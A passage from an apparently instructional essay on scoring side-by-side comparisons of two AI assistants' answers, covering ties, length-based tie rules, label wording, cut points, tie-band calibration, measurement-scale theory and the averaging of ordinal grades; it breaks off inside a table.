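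The drawback is that the evaluator can no longer tell a small difference from none. Suppose the company's grader had to pick a winner on the three items it graded "same". A's ten wins to seven could become anything from 13–7 to 10–10, and its *net wins* (items on which it did better minus items on which it did worse) could be anything from 0 to 6 instead of 3. If the grader picked at random, the three items would add noise with a standard deviation of √3, or about 1.7 net wins. If it favoured the more assertive or long-winded answer, as graders did in tests by Tripathi and colleagues, all three items might go to the same system.

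HelpSteer2-Preference did not let annotators choose a tie, but averaging their grades still produced ties. If three annotators choose −1, −1 and 1, the average is −0.33, which rounds to 0. This kind of disagreement produced a zero for 22% of the pairs, and Wang and colleagues excluded those pairs from the training data. Excluding them makes sense when training a model to predict preferences, because an unclear preference may only add noise. But a company choosing between two assistants should keep such pairs, because it needs to know if the assistants are equally good on a fifth of its questions.

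An evaluator who has to use a forced choice can recover some ties by running each comparison in both orders and recording "same" when the winner changes. These reversals are more common on close pairs. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts in the two orders on 7% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and on 25% when they all came from one model.

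In WildBench, Lin and colleagues allow the grader to call two answers equal but instruct it to use that choice "sparingly". They don't specify how often that is, so a low tie rate may reflect the instruction as much as the models being compared.

"Same" can also mean that both answers were good or that both were useless. In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), people play two games built by AI systems and vote for the better one, with "tie" and "both bad" as separate options. The scoring counts either of these as half a win for each side, so the distinction appears only in the votes. The company could record "same" and tick a separate box when both answers fail.

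It should not give that box a numerical code. HelpSteer2-Preference uses −100 for "neither response is valid", and Wang and colleagues removed those entries before averaging. One −100 left in by mistake among 20 grades would lower the average by about 5, on a scale whose lowest grade is −3.

### When a slight win by a longer answer becomes a tie

WildBench also creates ties after grading. Because graders tend to prefer longer answers, it changes a slight win to a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the losing one. Strong wins stand regardless of length. The rule assumes that a preference for length can decide a close comparison but can't produce a "much better" on its own.

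The rule could reverse the result on the company's grades. Suppose A's answer was more than K characters longer than B's in six of A's nine slight wins, and B's answer was not more than K characters longer than A's in either of B's two slight wins. A's record would change from ten wins and seven losses to four wins and seven losses.

Whether that would be a correction or a new error depends on whether the extra text was useful detail or padding, which a character count can't distinguish. In a related test, LMSYS compared GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers with and without an instruction to explain things in as much detail as possible. The detailed answers were 28% longer, and the model's win rate against the older GPT-4 rose from 23% to 30% with GPT-4 Turbo as the grader and from 28% to 41% with Claude 3 Opus. An instruction to be chatty made the answers 10–14% longer but raised the win rate by less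 than one point with either grader. Detail may therefore have raised the win rate more than length did, although the chatty answers were also shorter than the detailed ones.

Lin and colleagues tried values of K from 100 to 1,000, as well as no limit, and chose 500 because it gave the highest correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena. Across 14 models, the rule raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.973 to 0.976. Across the top six, the correlation stayed at 0.984, and the rank correlation across all 14 fell from 0.978 to 0.974. So the rule barely affected how well WildBench matched the human ranking, but it could still determine the result of a comparison between two systems if one writes much more than the other.

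A limit of 500 characters is also a larger share of the answer for some tasks than for others. Llama 3 70B's answers on WildBench averaged about 3,000 characters, so 500 was about a sixth of a typical answer. Instructions for resetting a password might take 400 characters, and an answer 500 characters longer would be more than twice that length. The company would do better to set the limit as a percentage, or to have someone read the comparisons in which a much longer answer won slightly. Either way, it should keep the original grades.

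### More grades for wins than for losses

Some evaluators use a lopsided set of grades, such as "much better", "somewhat better", "same" and "worse". This suits a test of whether a new version improves on a baseline. The team expects most of the results to be improvements, so the extra grade goes there. If the team plans to investigate every item that got worse, it may not need to grade how much worse each one is.

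P.800 also includes a one-sided scale for tests in which listeners compare processed speech with the original. Its five grades run from inaudible degradation to very annoying degradation, with no grade for speech that sounds better than the original. This works as long as processing can only make the speech worse. For processing that might also improve the sound, the ITU offers the symmetric seven-category scale.

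A new version of an AI system can give better answers to some prompts and worse answers to others. On the lopsided scale, which has two grades for better but only one for worse, the company's grades for A would be 1 much better, 9 somewhat better, 3 same and 7 worse. A system with seven trivial losses and the same other grades would have the same record as A, five of whose seven losses were large. Any average of the grades would treat all seven losses alike.

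Lopsided grades also can't be reversed. If the company wants to describe B relative to A, it knows that B was worse on ten items, the same on three and better on seven, but not on which of those seven B was much better. This is a problem in side-by-side grading when the evaluator runs each comparison in both orders and translates the second set of grades back. If the grader calls B "worse" in the second run, the evaluator can't tell whether A was somewhat or much better.

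It is safer to grade on a symmetric scale and, if readers need only one category for worse answers, merge "somewhat worse" with "much worse" in the report. The company can then still look up the five large losses.

### Wording the labels

Small changes in wording can move the boundaries between grades. "About the same", the middle label in P.800, makes it easy for listeners to overlook small differences. WildBench's "of the same quality" is stricter wording, and WildBench also asks for it to be used sparingly. "Slightly better" probably covers smaller differences than "somewhat better". An evaluator who wants to compare results from two tests should therefore use identical labels in both.

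The labels should also describe only the size of the difference. The middle grade in CARE is "clearly better", which could refer to size or to certainty. If two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake in one, the other is clearly better, but only slightly. "Significantly better" has a similar problem, because some graders may associate it with statistical significance. "Much better" avoids both problems.

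Number labels can also bias the grader. In CARE, 0 means that the first answer is far superior and 6 means that the second is. Zhao and colleagues later subtracted 3 from every grade because model graders tend to lean towards positive values. This centres the scale on zero, but a grader that leaned towards 5 and 6 would still favour the second answer, with its grades now recorded as 2 and 3. Running the comparison in both orders would help, as would asking for words or letters. WildBench asks for replies such as "A++" and "B+", which name the winner.

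Even with good adjectives, the grader has to decide how large a difference counts as "much". LMSYS's two graders often disagreed on this, and could apply the same label differently even when they found the same error. GPT-4 Turbo heavily penalized errors that led to a wrong final answer, while Claude 3 Opus tended to treat the errors it found as minor. The difference showed most in coding and mathematics, where a small slip can ruin the result.

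One remedy is to define each label by a consequence for the user. The company could ask whether a member of staff could send each answer to a customer as it is, would have to make small fixes first, or would have to redo the work. It could then grade A relative to B as follows.

| | B: use as it is | B: small fixes | B: redo the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: use as it is** | Same | Somewhat better | Much better |
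| **A: small fixes** | Somewhat worse | Same | Much better |
| **A: redo the work** | Much worse | Much worse | Same, both failed |

Here "much better" means that staff would have to redo the work with one answer but not with the other. A wrong figure in an otherwise polished refund letter might need only a small fix, but if it changes whether the customer gets a refund at all, staff would have to redo the letter. The grader judges what someone would do about an error rather than how serious the error feels.

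Lin and colleagues' definitions for separate scores already work partly this way. On their ten-point scale, an answer that scores 3 or 4 does not meaningfully help the user solve the problem, while a 7 or 8 is good but could be improved. Written standards also seem to make graders more consistent. When Feng and colleagues had a grader write its criteria once for each question and apply them to every pair of answers, inconsistencies between the two orders fell by 16%. They tested criteria for good answers, not definitions of grades, so the company should still test its own definitions on a few pairs.

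Anchored labels can hide differences within a category. With this table, two answers that both need small fixes are graded "same", even if one needs two fixes and the other needs ten. If that difference matters, the company can add a category. The definitions also don't make the steps between categories equal, since redoing a letter may take twice as long as fixing it or 20 times as long.

### Where the cut points fall

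If the grades come from separate scores, the evaluator has to choose the *cut points*, the score gaps at which one category gives way to the next. Suppose the company scores both systems on ten other items and gets these gaps for A minus B:

+1, +1, +2, +2, +3, −4, −5, −1, 0, +1

The gaps add up to zero, so the two systems have the same average score. The number of wins depends on the *tie band*, the range of gaps that the company records as "same".

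| Gaps recorded as "same" | A better | Same | B better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 only | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| Up to 1 either way | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Up to 2 either way | 1 | 7 | 2 |

A wins 6 to 3 with the narrowest band, but B wins 2 to 1 with the widest, even though the answers and scores are the same in all three rows. A has many small leads and B has two large ones, so a wider band removes more of A's wins than B's.

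The company also has to decide where "much better" begins. With gaps up to 1 recorded as "same", a cutoff of 3 gives A one "much better" win and two "somewhat better" wins, and gives B two "much better" wins. If the cutoff is 4, all three of A's wins are "somewhat better", and B's two are still "much better".

HelpSteer2-Preference gives some idea of where people put these boundaries, because its annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness on a five-point scale. The ratings differed by one point in 58.0% of slight preferences and by three or four points in 93.4% of strong preferences. The boundaries were not sharp, however, and Wang and colleagues also found pairs with no overall preference even though the ratings differed by a point or more.

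These figures don't transfer directly to the company's rubric, which has four criteria and totals from 4 to 20. On that rubric, a gap of 4 could mean one point on each criterion or four points on accuracy alone. No cut point on the total can separate these two cases, so if a large loss of accuracy is worse than four small losses, the company should give accuracy more weight in the rubric.

The cut points should be the same distance from zero on both sides. If a gap of +2 is needed for "somewhat better" but −1 is enough for "somewhat worse", the winner can depend on which system the company calls A.

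### Calibrating the tie band

The evaluator can set the tie band so that scores tie about as often as people call two answers equal. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) did this in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* when they checked a benchmark for long research reports against human rankings. Their experts gave gold, silver and bronze medals to three reports at a time and could award ties. The benchmark's scores took many possible values, so the researchers needed a threshold for how close two scores had to be to count as equal. They chose the threshold that brought the share of tied scores closest to the share of human ties, and took the smaller one if two did equally well.

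The company could adapt the method as follows:

1. Set aside some pairs of answers that will not be part of the test.
2. Have staff grade these pairs, with "same" allowed, and record how often they use it.
3. Score the same answers with the rubric and calculate the gaps.
4. Find the tie band that gives the closest share of ties.
5. Write the band down and apply it to the test.

If the gaps on the spare pairs have the same spread as the ten above, the three bands would count 10%, 50% and 70% of the pairs as ties. If staff call 40% of the pairs "same", the closest match is the middle band, which covers gaps up to 1. If they call 25% "same", the closest match is the band that covers only a gap of 0. These matches are rough because whole-number scores allow no band between the two.

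The human tie rate needs to be fairly precise for this to work. With 30 pairs and 12 ties, the rate is 40%, but its margin of error is about 18 points either way. The true rate could be as low as 22%, which the narrowest band would match better. With 100 pairs and 40 ties, the margin is about 10 points, and the middle band is the best match across almost the whole range.

Staff and the tie band might each call 40 pairs equal but choose largely different pairs. The company should check how many of the ties coincide, and improve the rubric if few do. People also disagree with each other about ties. Hwang and colleagues' experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. The paper reports 82.9% agreement with half credit when only one expert called a tie, but even half credit for every disagreement could raise the 55.0% only to 77.5%.

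Hwang and colleagues set a separate threshold for each set of data, using the same data they were comparing. That was reasonable for putting scores and human rankings into the same form. A company that wants to know which system is better should set the threshold on separate pairs, so that the score gaps in the test don't influence the rule that decides the winner.

The company could also set the band without human ties, by running system A twice on the same prompts and scoring both sets of answers. Any gaps would come from chance, since the system is the same, and a band wide enough to cover most of them would stop the company from recording noise as wins. If the scores are very steady, though, this band may be too narrow, because a gap of 1 might be real and still make no difference to any customer. In that case the company should set the band by the smallest gap that would change what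 its staff do with the answer.

Whichever guide it uses, the company has to fix the band before it sees the test scores. All three bands in the example are defensible, so someone who prefers A could argue that any difference should count, someone who prefers B could argue that gaps of 1 and 2 are noise, and each would get the winner they wanted from the same ten items. If the company has already seen the scores, it should publish the results for all three bands, 6–3, 3–2 and 1–2, and say that the winner depends on the band.

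## Why the grades give order but not distance

When the company sets a tie band of 2 points, it assumes that 2 points represent the same amount of quality everywhere on the rubric. But going from a total of 6 to 8 might turn a useless answer into a barely usable one, while going from 17 to 19 might only tidy the phrasing. The company makes a similar assumption if it codes "much better" as 2 and "somewhat better" as 1. In the mid-twentieth century, psychologists and economists worked out what someone would need to know before making such assumptions.

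### Recodings that lose nothing

In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to find out whether anyone can measure a sensation, such as how loud a sound seems. Its 19 members still disagreed when they published their final report in 1940. Their test case was a loudness scale that S. S. Stevens had helped devise. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens replied that the committee was really arguing about the meaning of "measurement".

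Stevens defined measurement broadly, as assigning numbers to things according to a rule. Different rules produce different types of scale. A scale's type depends on which changes to its numbers would preserve all the information they carry.

| Scale | What the measurer can find out | Recodings that lose nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things belong to the same class | Any that gives different classes different numbers | Numbers on football shirts |
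| Ordinal | Also which of two things is greater | Any that keeps the order | Hardness of minerals |
| Interval | Also whether two differences are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also whether two ratios are equal | Multiplying by a positive constant | Length |

A scale is an interval scale only if someone can tell whether two differences are equal. Assigning equally spaced numbers to the categories doesn't make that possible.

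The type of scale also determines which summaries are safe to use. Recoding an ordinal scale keeps the items in the same order, so the median still picks out the same item. An item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the recoding is one that an interval scale allows.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this idea into a definition. A numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every recoding the scale permits. If yesterday's high was 100 degrees Fahrenheit and today's was 110, today's figure is 1.10 times yesterday's. In Celsius the highs are 37.8 and 43.3, and the ratio is 1.15, so "Today was 1.10 times as hot as yesterday" is meaningless. Statements about ratios of temperature differences are meaningful. If the highs on three days are 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit, the first rise is 0.95 times the second,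 and it is still 0.95 times the second in Celsius.

"Meaningless" is used here in a technical sense, for claims whose truth depends on the choice of scale. "Today's high was 1.10 times yesterday's in Fahrenheit" is clear and true, but the ratio would be different in Celsius.

The company can apply the same test to statements about its 20 grades. The claim that A beat B on more items than it lost is meaningful, because no recoding that keeps the order can turn a win into a loss. But whether the average grade favours B depends on how much "much better" counts, so a claim about the average is not meaningful.

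### Subtracting one ordinal score from another

Suppose the company gives each answer a single overall score from 1 to 5, and gets these results on two items:

| Item | A's score | B's score | Score gap | Score gap with 5 recoded as 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a refund letter | 5 | 4 | +1 | +6 |
| Plan a data migration | 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | | | −1 | +4 |

The recoding keeps the scores in order but turns B's one-point lead into a four-point lead for A. Changing 5 to 10 could bring the scores closer to the truth. If graders reserve a 5 for answers that a customer can use without help, the step from 4 to 5 may well be the largest on the scale.

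The problem affects comparisons between two leads as well as totals. Let the four steps on the scale be s₁ (from 1 to 2), s₂ (from 2 to 3), s₃ (from 3 to 4) and s₄ (from 4 to 5). An ordinal scale guarantees only that each step is positive. A lead of 5 against 3 is s₃ + s₄, so it must be larger than a lead of 5 against 4, which is s₄. But a lead of 3 against 1 is s₁ + s₂, and the grades don't determine whether that is larger or smaller than s₄.

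In general, one gap is certain to be larger than another only if it contains the other. A five-point scale allows ten different gaps in A's favour, which make 45 pairs of gaps. One gap contains the other in 25 of those pairs, but in the remaining 20 the scores don't determine which gap is larger. Differences between ordinal scores are therefore only partially ordered, and a rule that calls every one-point gap "somewhat better" and every larger gap "much better" assumes an order that the scores don't establish.

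When marks for several criteria are added up, the recoding can even change which answer is ahead. Suppose A gets 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and B gets 4 for both. B wins 8 to 7. If 5 is recoded as 10, A wins 12 to 8. The order of the totals is sure to survive recoding only when one answer scores at least as well as the other on every criterion.

Williams (2021) argues in *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* that adding several ordinal ratings does not produce an interval scale, though some methodologists have claimed it does. Adding ratings may bring their distribution closer to a bell curve, but it provides no way to tell whether two differences are equal.

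### Ranking the differences themselves

A side-by-side grader judges the difference between two answers directly, without subtracting one score from another. If it grades A much better on the refund letter and somewhat better on the password reset, it has ranked the first difference as larger than the second. Subtracting ordinal quality scores can't reliably give that ranking, because the scores only put the answers in order. Ranked differences therefore contain more information, and under some conditions they are enough to recover distances.

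According to Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, the economist Vilfredo Pareto noted in 1909 that a consumer might know whether one change brought more satisfaction than another, but he thought such comparisons too imprecise for science. Oskar Lange took up the idea in 1934, and the mathematician Franz Alt soon gave a sound proof that a ranking of changes can determine a scale of satisfaction. Suppes and Winet (1955), in *An Axiomatization of Utility Based on the Notion of Utility Differences*, proved a similar result and described how an experimenter might collect these comparisons.

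In one example, a housewife owns none of six household appliances. The experimenter gives her a toaster and a floor waxer, then lets her swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. Her choice shows which swap she thinks is the bigger improvement. After enough of these choices, she has ranked all the differences against each other.

Rankings of the differences between answers can produce distances if there are enough answers to find midpoints. Suppose an evaluator has an enormous stock of answers to one prompt and gives the worst a quality of 0 and the best a quality of 1. The evaluator then looks for an answer whose lead over the worst equals the best answer's lead over it. That answer must have a quality of 0.5. The same search between 0 and 0.5 finds an answer at 0.25, and the search between 0.5 and 1 finds one at 0.75. After ten rounds the markers are 1/1024 apart,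 and every other answer falls on a marker or between two neighbours. The evaluator only has to judge whether one lead is larger than, smaller than or equal to another. The only arbitrary choices are the values 0 and 1, which set the zero and the unit, so the result is an interval scale.

### The conditions for a scale

For this to work, the grader's judgments have to be consistent and the stock of answers has to be rich enough. The axioms state both requirements exactly. In them, *ab* ≽ *cd* means that answer *a*'s lead over *b* is at least as large as *c*'s lead over *d*, where a lead is negative if the first answer is worse. Similarly, *ab* ≻ *cd* means that the first lead is strictly larger, and *ab* ~ *cd* means that the two leads are equal.

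Suppes and Winet's own eleven axioms ignore direction, so that *a*'s difference from *b* equals *b*'s difference from *a*. Baccelli and Mongin point out that this is a strange assumption about preferences, since it makes a person indifferent between moving up and moving down. Signed grades need the direction. Suppes and Zinnes give a version that keeps it:

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
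| Completeness | *ab* ≽ *cd* or *cd* ≽ *ab* | The grader can compare any two leads |
| Transitivity | If *ab* ≽ *cd* and *cd* ≽ *ef*, then *ab* ≽ *ef* | The ranking of leads contains no cycles |
| Reversal | If *ab* ≽ *cd*, then *dc* ≽ *ba* | Swapping the answers within both pairs reverses the ranking |
| Exchange | If *ab* ≽ *cd*, then *ac* ≽ *bd* | If *a* leads *b* by at least as much as *c* leads *d*, then *a* leads *c* by at least as much as *b* leads *d* |
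| Midpoints | For any *a* and *b* there is an *m* with *am* ~ *mb* | Some answer lies halfway between any two others |
| Continuity | If *a* is better than *b* and *ab* ≻ *cd*, there is an *e* between *a* and *b* with *ae* ≽ *cd* | The larger lead can shrink a little without falling below the smaller one |
| Archimedean | If *a* is better than *b* and *cd* ≽ *ab*, then *cd* divides into finitely many equal leads, none larger than *ab* | No lead is infinitely larger than another |

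The theorem says that if all seven hold, there is a quality score *q* such that

*ab* ≽ *cd* exactly when *q*(*a*) − *q*(*b*) ≥ *q*(*c*) − *q*(*d*)

and any other score that does the same job equals α*q* + β, with α greater than zero. Those are the recodings that an interval scale allows.

Suppes and Winet include a further axiom about adjacent differences, which is the easiest one for an evaluator to test. In the signed notation:

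If *ab* ≽ *de* and *bc* ≽ *ef*, then *ac* ≽ *df*

Suppose one staircase goes down from *a* to *c* with a landing at *b*, and another goes down from *d* to *f* with a landing at *e*. If each flight of the first is at least as high as the matching flight of the second, the whole first staircase is at least as high as the second. In Suppes and Zinnes's version, this condition follows from the other axioms. Exchange turns *ab* ≽ *de* into *ad* ≽ *be*, and *bc* ≽ *ef* into *be* ≽ *cf*. Transitivity then gives *ad* ≽ *cf*, and another exchange gives *ac* ≽ *df*.

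Reversing a comparison should flip the sign of its code, because if A is "much better" than B, then B is "much worse" than A by the same amount. With "same" as 0 and "somewhat better" as 1, the five codes are *k*, 1, 0, −1 and −*k*. If a single number is to stand for each category, the only unknown is the strength ratio *k*. The order of the grades shows that *k* is greater than 1.

Even with a perfect set of judgments, an evaluator must still choose whether to represent a lead by subtraction or division, and averaging differences assumes subtraction. Baccelli and Mongin note that the scale is unique only if one represents a lead by subtraction. Suppose three answers have qualities of 1, 2 and 3, so the two steps are equal. Replacing each quality *q* with 2 to the power *q* gives 2, 4 and 8, where the differences are unequal but the ratios are equal. Ranking leads by ratio on the new numbers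 gives the same order as ranking them by difference on the old ones, so no judgment about which lead is larger could be a reason to prefer one version over the other.

### Why five categories fall short

The company's grades are far from meeting the theorem's conditions. The midpoint axiom alone requires infinitely many answers unless all the answers are equally good. Suppes and Winet admit that a set of six appliances can't satisfy their axioms, though they expected larger sets to come closer.

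Suppes and Zinnes show how much the number of answers matters. Suppose there are three answers, and the grader says that the best leads the middle one by more than the middle one leads the worst. If the worst has a quality of 1 and the middle one 1.5, the best can have any quality above 2, such as 2.1 or 200. With 20 or more answers, and no very large or very small intervals among them, a complete ranking of the differences leaves little room to change any of the qualities.

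Each of the company's 20 items is a pair of answers to a different prompt, and no answer appears in more than one comparison. The combining rule applies only when two comparisons share an answer, so the company can never use it here. The company could give every "somewhat better" a lead of 1 and every "much better" a lead of 1.1, 5, or 100, and any of these choices would be consistent with all 20 grades.

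Two leads in the same broad category can also differ in size, and the label doesn't show which is larger. Suppose A is somewhat better than B, B is somewhat better than C, and A is somewhat better than C. If "somewhat better" were a fixed amount *d*, then *d* + *d* would equal *d*, which is true only if *d* is zero, so the label must cover a range of amounts.

The grade "same" also covers a range of differences. A grader may see no difference between each answer in a chain and the next, yet clearly see that the first is better than the last. Suppes and Zinnes describe this with a threshold, where the grader prefers *a* to *b* only if *a*'s quality exceeds *b*'s by more than a fixed amount. They prove that a scale exists for such graders, at least when the number of distinguishable answers is finite, but they found no simple account of how tightly the judgments determine its numbers.

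An evaluator also can't confirm that a numerical scale fits the grades by checking the consistency axioms on a limited set of answers. Dana Scott and Suppes proved in 1958 that no simple finite list of axioms identifies exactly which rankings of differences over finite sets a numerical scale can represent. A grader could satisfy completeness, transitivity, reversal and exchange on every answer in the set and still rank the differences between answers in a way that no scale can reproduce.

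A finite set of answers is enough in one practical case, when an evaluator can assemble a ladder of reference answers, each of which the grader judges to be better than the one below it by the same amount. The first four axioms, together with this equal spacing, guarantee an interval scale for the ladder. The evaluator can then place a new answer between two rungs, much as a chemist weighs a sample against a set of standard weights. The placement is crude when the rungs are far apart, and each prompt needs its own ladder.

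### Testing the grades with a third answer

The company could at least test whether its grader's labels behave like ranges of a single quantity. It would need a third answer, C, to some of the prompts, perhaps from the assistant it uses now. The grader would then compare A with B, B with C, and A with C in separate sessions, seeing each pair in both orders.

Let "somewhat better" begin at a lead of *c*₁ and "much better" at a lead of *c*₂, with the same cut points for "worse". Adding the leads shows what the third grade can be:

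| A against B | B against C | Possible grades for A against C |
|---|---|---|
| Somewhat better | Somewhat better | Somewhat or much better |
| Much better | Somewhat better | Much better |
| Much better | Somewhat worse | Same, somewhat better or much better |
| Somewhat better | Somewhat worse | Same, or somewhat better or worse |
| Same | Same | Same, or better or worse |

The first two rows are the strictest. If the grader calls A much better than B and B somewhat better than C, but A only somewhat better than C, the grades contradict each other. The last row rules out almost nothing, because two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

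Some patterns that the table allows also show how the cut points compare. If two "somewhat better" steps add up to only "somewhat better", their total is at least 2*c*₁ and less than *c*₂, so the cut point for "much better" is more than twice the cut point for "somewhat better". If two "same" steps add up to "much better", their total is less than 2*c*₁ and at least *c*₂, so the cut point for "much better" is less than twice the cut point for "somewhat better". A grader with fixed cut points can't produce both patterns. If both keep appearing on the same kind of prompt, the labels are shifting from one comparison to the next.

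A single contradictory triple proves little, since any of the three grades may be a mistake. The company should repeat the comparisons and look for contradictions that persist.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues ran a simpler version of this check. Their graders compared answers to the same question two at a time, in both orders, and a disagreement between the orders counted as a tie. The researchers then looked for contradictions within sets of four or five answers:

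| Grader | Sets of four with a contradiction | Sets of five with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.23% | 15.22% |
| GPT-4o | 11.70% | 24.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.26% | 37.03% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.42% | 54.69% |

The 15.22% is the share of five-answer sets with at least one contradictory triple, and it should not be read as the share of triples that are contradictory. Each set of five contains ten triples, and one contradictory triple is enough to count the whole set. A set of four contains four triples, so if 7.23% of those sets are counted, between 1.8% and 7.2% of their triples were contradictory.

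Many of those contradictions may also be harmless. Wang and colleagues count it as an error when a grader ties A with B and B with C but prefers A to C, though a grader that can't see small differences would be expected to do this. They report that most of the errors come from ties. They cut the error rate for sets of five from 15.22% to 4.40% with Llama 3.1 70B by combining the grader's probabilities for a win, a tie and a loss across both orders.

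These are older models, and *TrustJudge* covers only wins, ties and losses. A grader could pass that test perfectly and still call A much better than B, B somewhat better than C, and A only somewhat better than C. The company would have to run the stricter test itself.

How often graders prefer one answer to another may not measure the distance between them either. An example from the statistician Leonard Savage, which Baccelli and Mongin retell, shows why. A boy can't decide between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, though he leans slightly towards the pony. He can't decide between the pony and a fancy bicycle either, though he leans slightly towards the bicycle. But he chooses the fancy bicycle over the ordinary one without hesitation. If the strength of his leanings measured distance, two small differences would have to add up to a large one. His certainty shows that the bicycles are easy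 to compare, but the gap in value between them may still be small. In the same way, every grader may prefer an answer that differs from its rival only by one corrected typing error.

### The same label on different prompts

The discussion so far covers answers to one prompt, but the company wants to combine grades from 20, and "much better" may mean a larger difference on one prompt than on another. On the password reset, the grader might choose "much better" because B left out a step that the customer would quickly work out. On the data migration, it might choose the same label because B's plan would have destroyed the customer's records. The grader sees one item at a time, so it can't check that the label means the same amount on both.

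A perfect interval scale for each prompt wouldn't solve this, because each scale would have its own arbitrary unit. Suppose A led by 2 units on the password reset and trailed by 1 unit on the migration. Adding the gaps would put A ahead by 1. But if one migration unit equals three password units, the total in password units is 2 − 3 = −1, and B is ahead. Subtracting B's score from A's removes each scale's arbitrary zero but not its arbitrary unit. Counting wins and losses avoids the problem, since changing the unit can't turn a lead into a deficit, though a count gives every prompt equal weight.

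The company could compare leads across prompts using the method in Suppes and Winet's appliance example. B is graded much better than A on five of the company's items. The company could pick two of these, tell staff that A will answer both customers, and let them replace one of A's answers with B's. If staff nearly always replace the migration plan, "much better" covers a larger lead on that prompt than on the other. Five items make ten pairs, so one person could judge them all in an afternoon.

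The company could instead ask staff how many minutes of their own time they would give up to make each replacement. Suppes and Winet suggest a similar question about money. They need to assume only that people pay more for a larger improvement, so paying twice as much need not mean that the improvement is twice as large.

Both methods mix the quality of the answers with the importance of the task. Staff may choose to fix the migration plan because a failed migration costs more, even if B's lead in writing quality is no greater. A company choosing an assistant may care about that comparison, but its results then describe the value of the answers to the company rather than the quality the rubric defines.

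People will also answer questions that have no good answer. Williams imagines asking whether *Saw IV* and *Maid in Manhattan* differ more in quality than *Maid in Manhattan* and *The Godfather*. Most people could answer, but their answers wouldn't show that film quality is a single quantity. The same doubt applies to comparing "quality" across a password reset and a migration plan, where the answers may be good in different ways. The axioms can be used to check this partly. If staff repeatedly choose to fix item 1 before item 2, item 2 before item 3, and item 3 before item 1, there is no single order of leads for the labels to reflect.

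### Football numbers and other objections

Stevens admitted that averages of ordinal data lead to "fruitful results" "in numerous instances", and he did not want to ban them. He warned, however, that they are inaccurate to the extent that the steps on the scale are unequal. Later textbooks often turned this warning into a rule against taking the mean of an ordinal scale, and many statisticians object to that rule.

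The best-known objection is a short story that the psychometrician Frederic Lord published in 1953. *A reanalysis of Lord's statistical treatment of football numbers* (Zand Scholten and Borsboom, 2009) retells it. A professor who feels guilty about averaging students' grades retires early, and the university provides a vending machine that sells numbers for football shirts. The first-year team complains that its numbers are too low and that the second-years are laughing. The professor consults a statistician, who averages the first-years' numbers and finds the mean far lower than chance would explain. The professor protests that football numbers are only labels and that nobody may average them. The statistician replies that "the numbers don't remember where they came from" and suggests drawing more samples from the machine. The professor draws many, and only two have a mean as low as the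 first-years', so someone must have tampered with the machine.

The average was evidently useful, even though the numbers on the shirts carry no order. Zand Scholten and Borsboom answer that the statistician was measuring the machine's bias towards low numbers, not any property of the players. That bias has real distances. If someone draws alternately from two machines, the combined draws have a mean exactly halfway between the two machines' means. The statistician's conclusion was about something that has an interval scale, so it didn't break Stevens's rule.

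The same distinction applies to the company's grades. If it codes them as 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2, a t-test can show whether the mean code differs from zero by more than chance would explain. Lord was right that this arithmetic works whatever the codes stand for. But the result describes the codes, and it applies to the quality of the answers only if equal gaps between codes represent equal differences in quality. Lord seems to have accepted this. In a 1954 follow-up, he wrote that for conclusions about an ordinal property to hold whatever the choice of scale, researchers should use methods that don't rely on the spacing. Zand Scholten and Borsboom found only three citations of that follow-up.

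Williams shows how much a t-test's result can depend on the numbers used to code ordered ratings. Four invented people rate their satisfaction with life, and the two with pets give the two highest ratings. With the ratings coded 1, 2, 3 and 4, a t-test comparing owners with non-owners gives a p-value of 0.106. With the codes 0, 1, 1,000 and 1,002, which keep the same order, the p-value falls below 0.001. A Mann–Whitney test, which uses only the ranks, gives a p-value of 0.33 with either set of codes.

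Williams nevertheless thinks that researchers need not follow Stevens's rules. A researcher who codes the ratings from 1 to 4 may not care what would happen under a bizarre alternative coding. Stevens's definitions are also too loose to support strict prohibitions, since they would allow the film question to produce an interval scale. Finally, statistical tests make assumptions about distributions and errors, but almost never about types of scale.

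So a test's assumptions can all hold while the spacing is wrong, and switching to a "non-parametric" test doesn't necessarily help. A permutation test, which shuffles the data to see what chance alone would produce, doesn't assume a bell curve, but if it compares means, its result still depends on the codes.

Williams adds that ordinal categories can also break a test's statistical assumptions. A scale with a top category records everything above it as that category, so the recorded value is furthest from the truth for the most extreme cases. On the company's scale, the lowest grade is "much worse", which covers both an answer that needs rewriting and one that destroys a customer's data. If a new version of an assistant makes its worst answers even worse, its grades may not change.

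Even after these objections, there is a limit to what an average can show. The company can decide that a "much worse" is three times as bad for it as a "somewhat worse", write that down before grading, and choose the assistant with the better average. It would then be claiming that one assistant is better under those weights, and recoding the grades can't overturn that claim because the weights are part of it. WildBench's ratio of 2 and Arena-Hard's ratio of 3 can both be reasonable choices of this kind. But if the company says that one assistant's answers are better on average by some amount of quality, it needs evidence about the size of the steps between grades, and neither the labels nor a significance test can supply it.

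## What can go wrong when the grades are averaged

The company has 20 grades for A relative to B: 1 much better, 9 somewhat better, 3 same, 2 somewhat worse and 5 much worse. With the codes *k*, 1, 0, −1 and −*k*, where *k* is the strength ratio, A's wins add *k* + 9 to the total and its losses subtract 5*k* + 2:

total = (k + 9) − (5k + 2) = 7 − 4k

| Strength ratio k | Total | Mean grade | System ahead | Standard error, 20 items | Standard error, 400 items |
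|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +0.15 | A | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| 1.5 | +1 | +0.05 | A | 0.25 | 0.06 |
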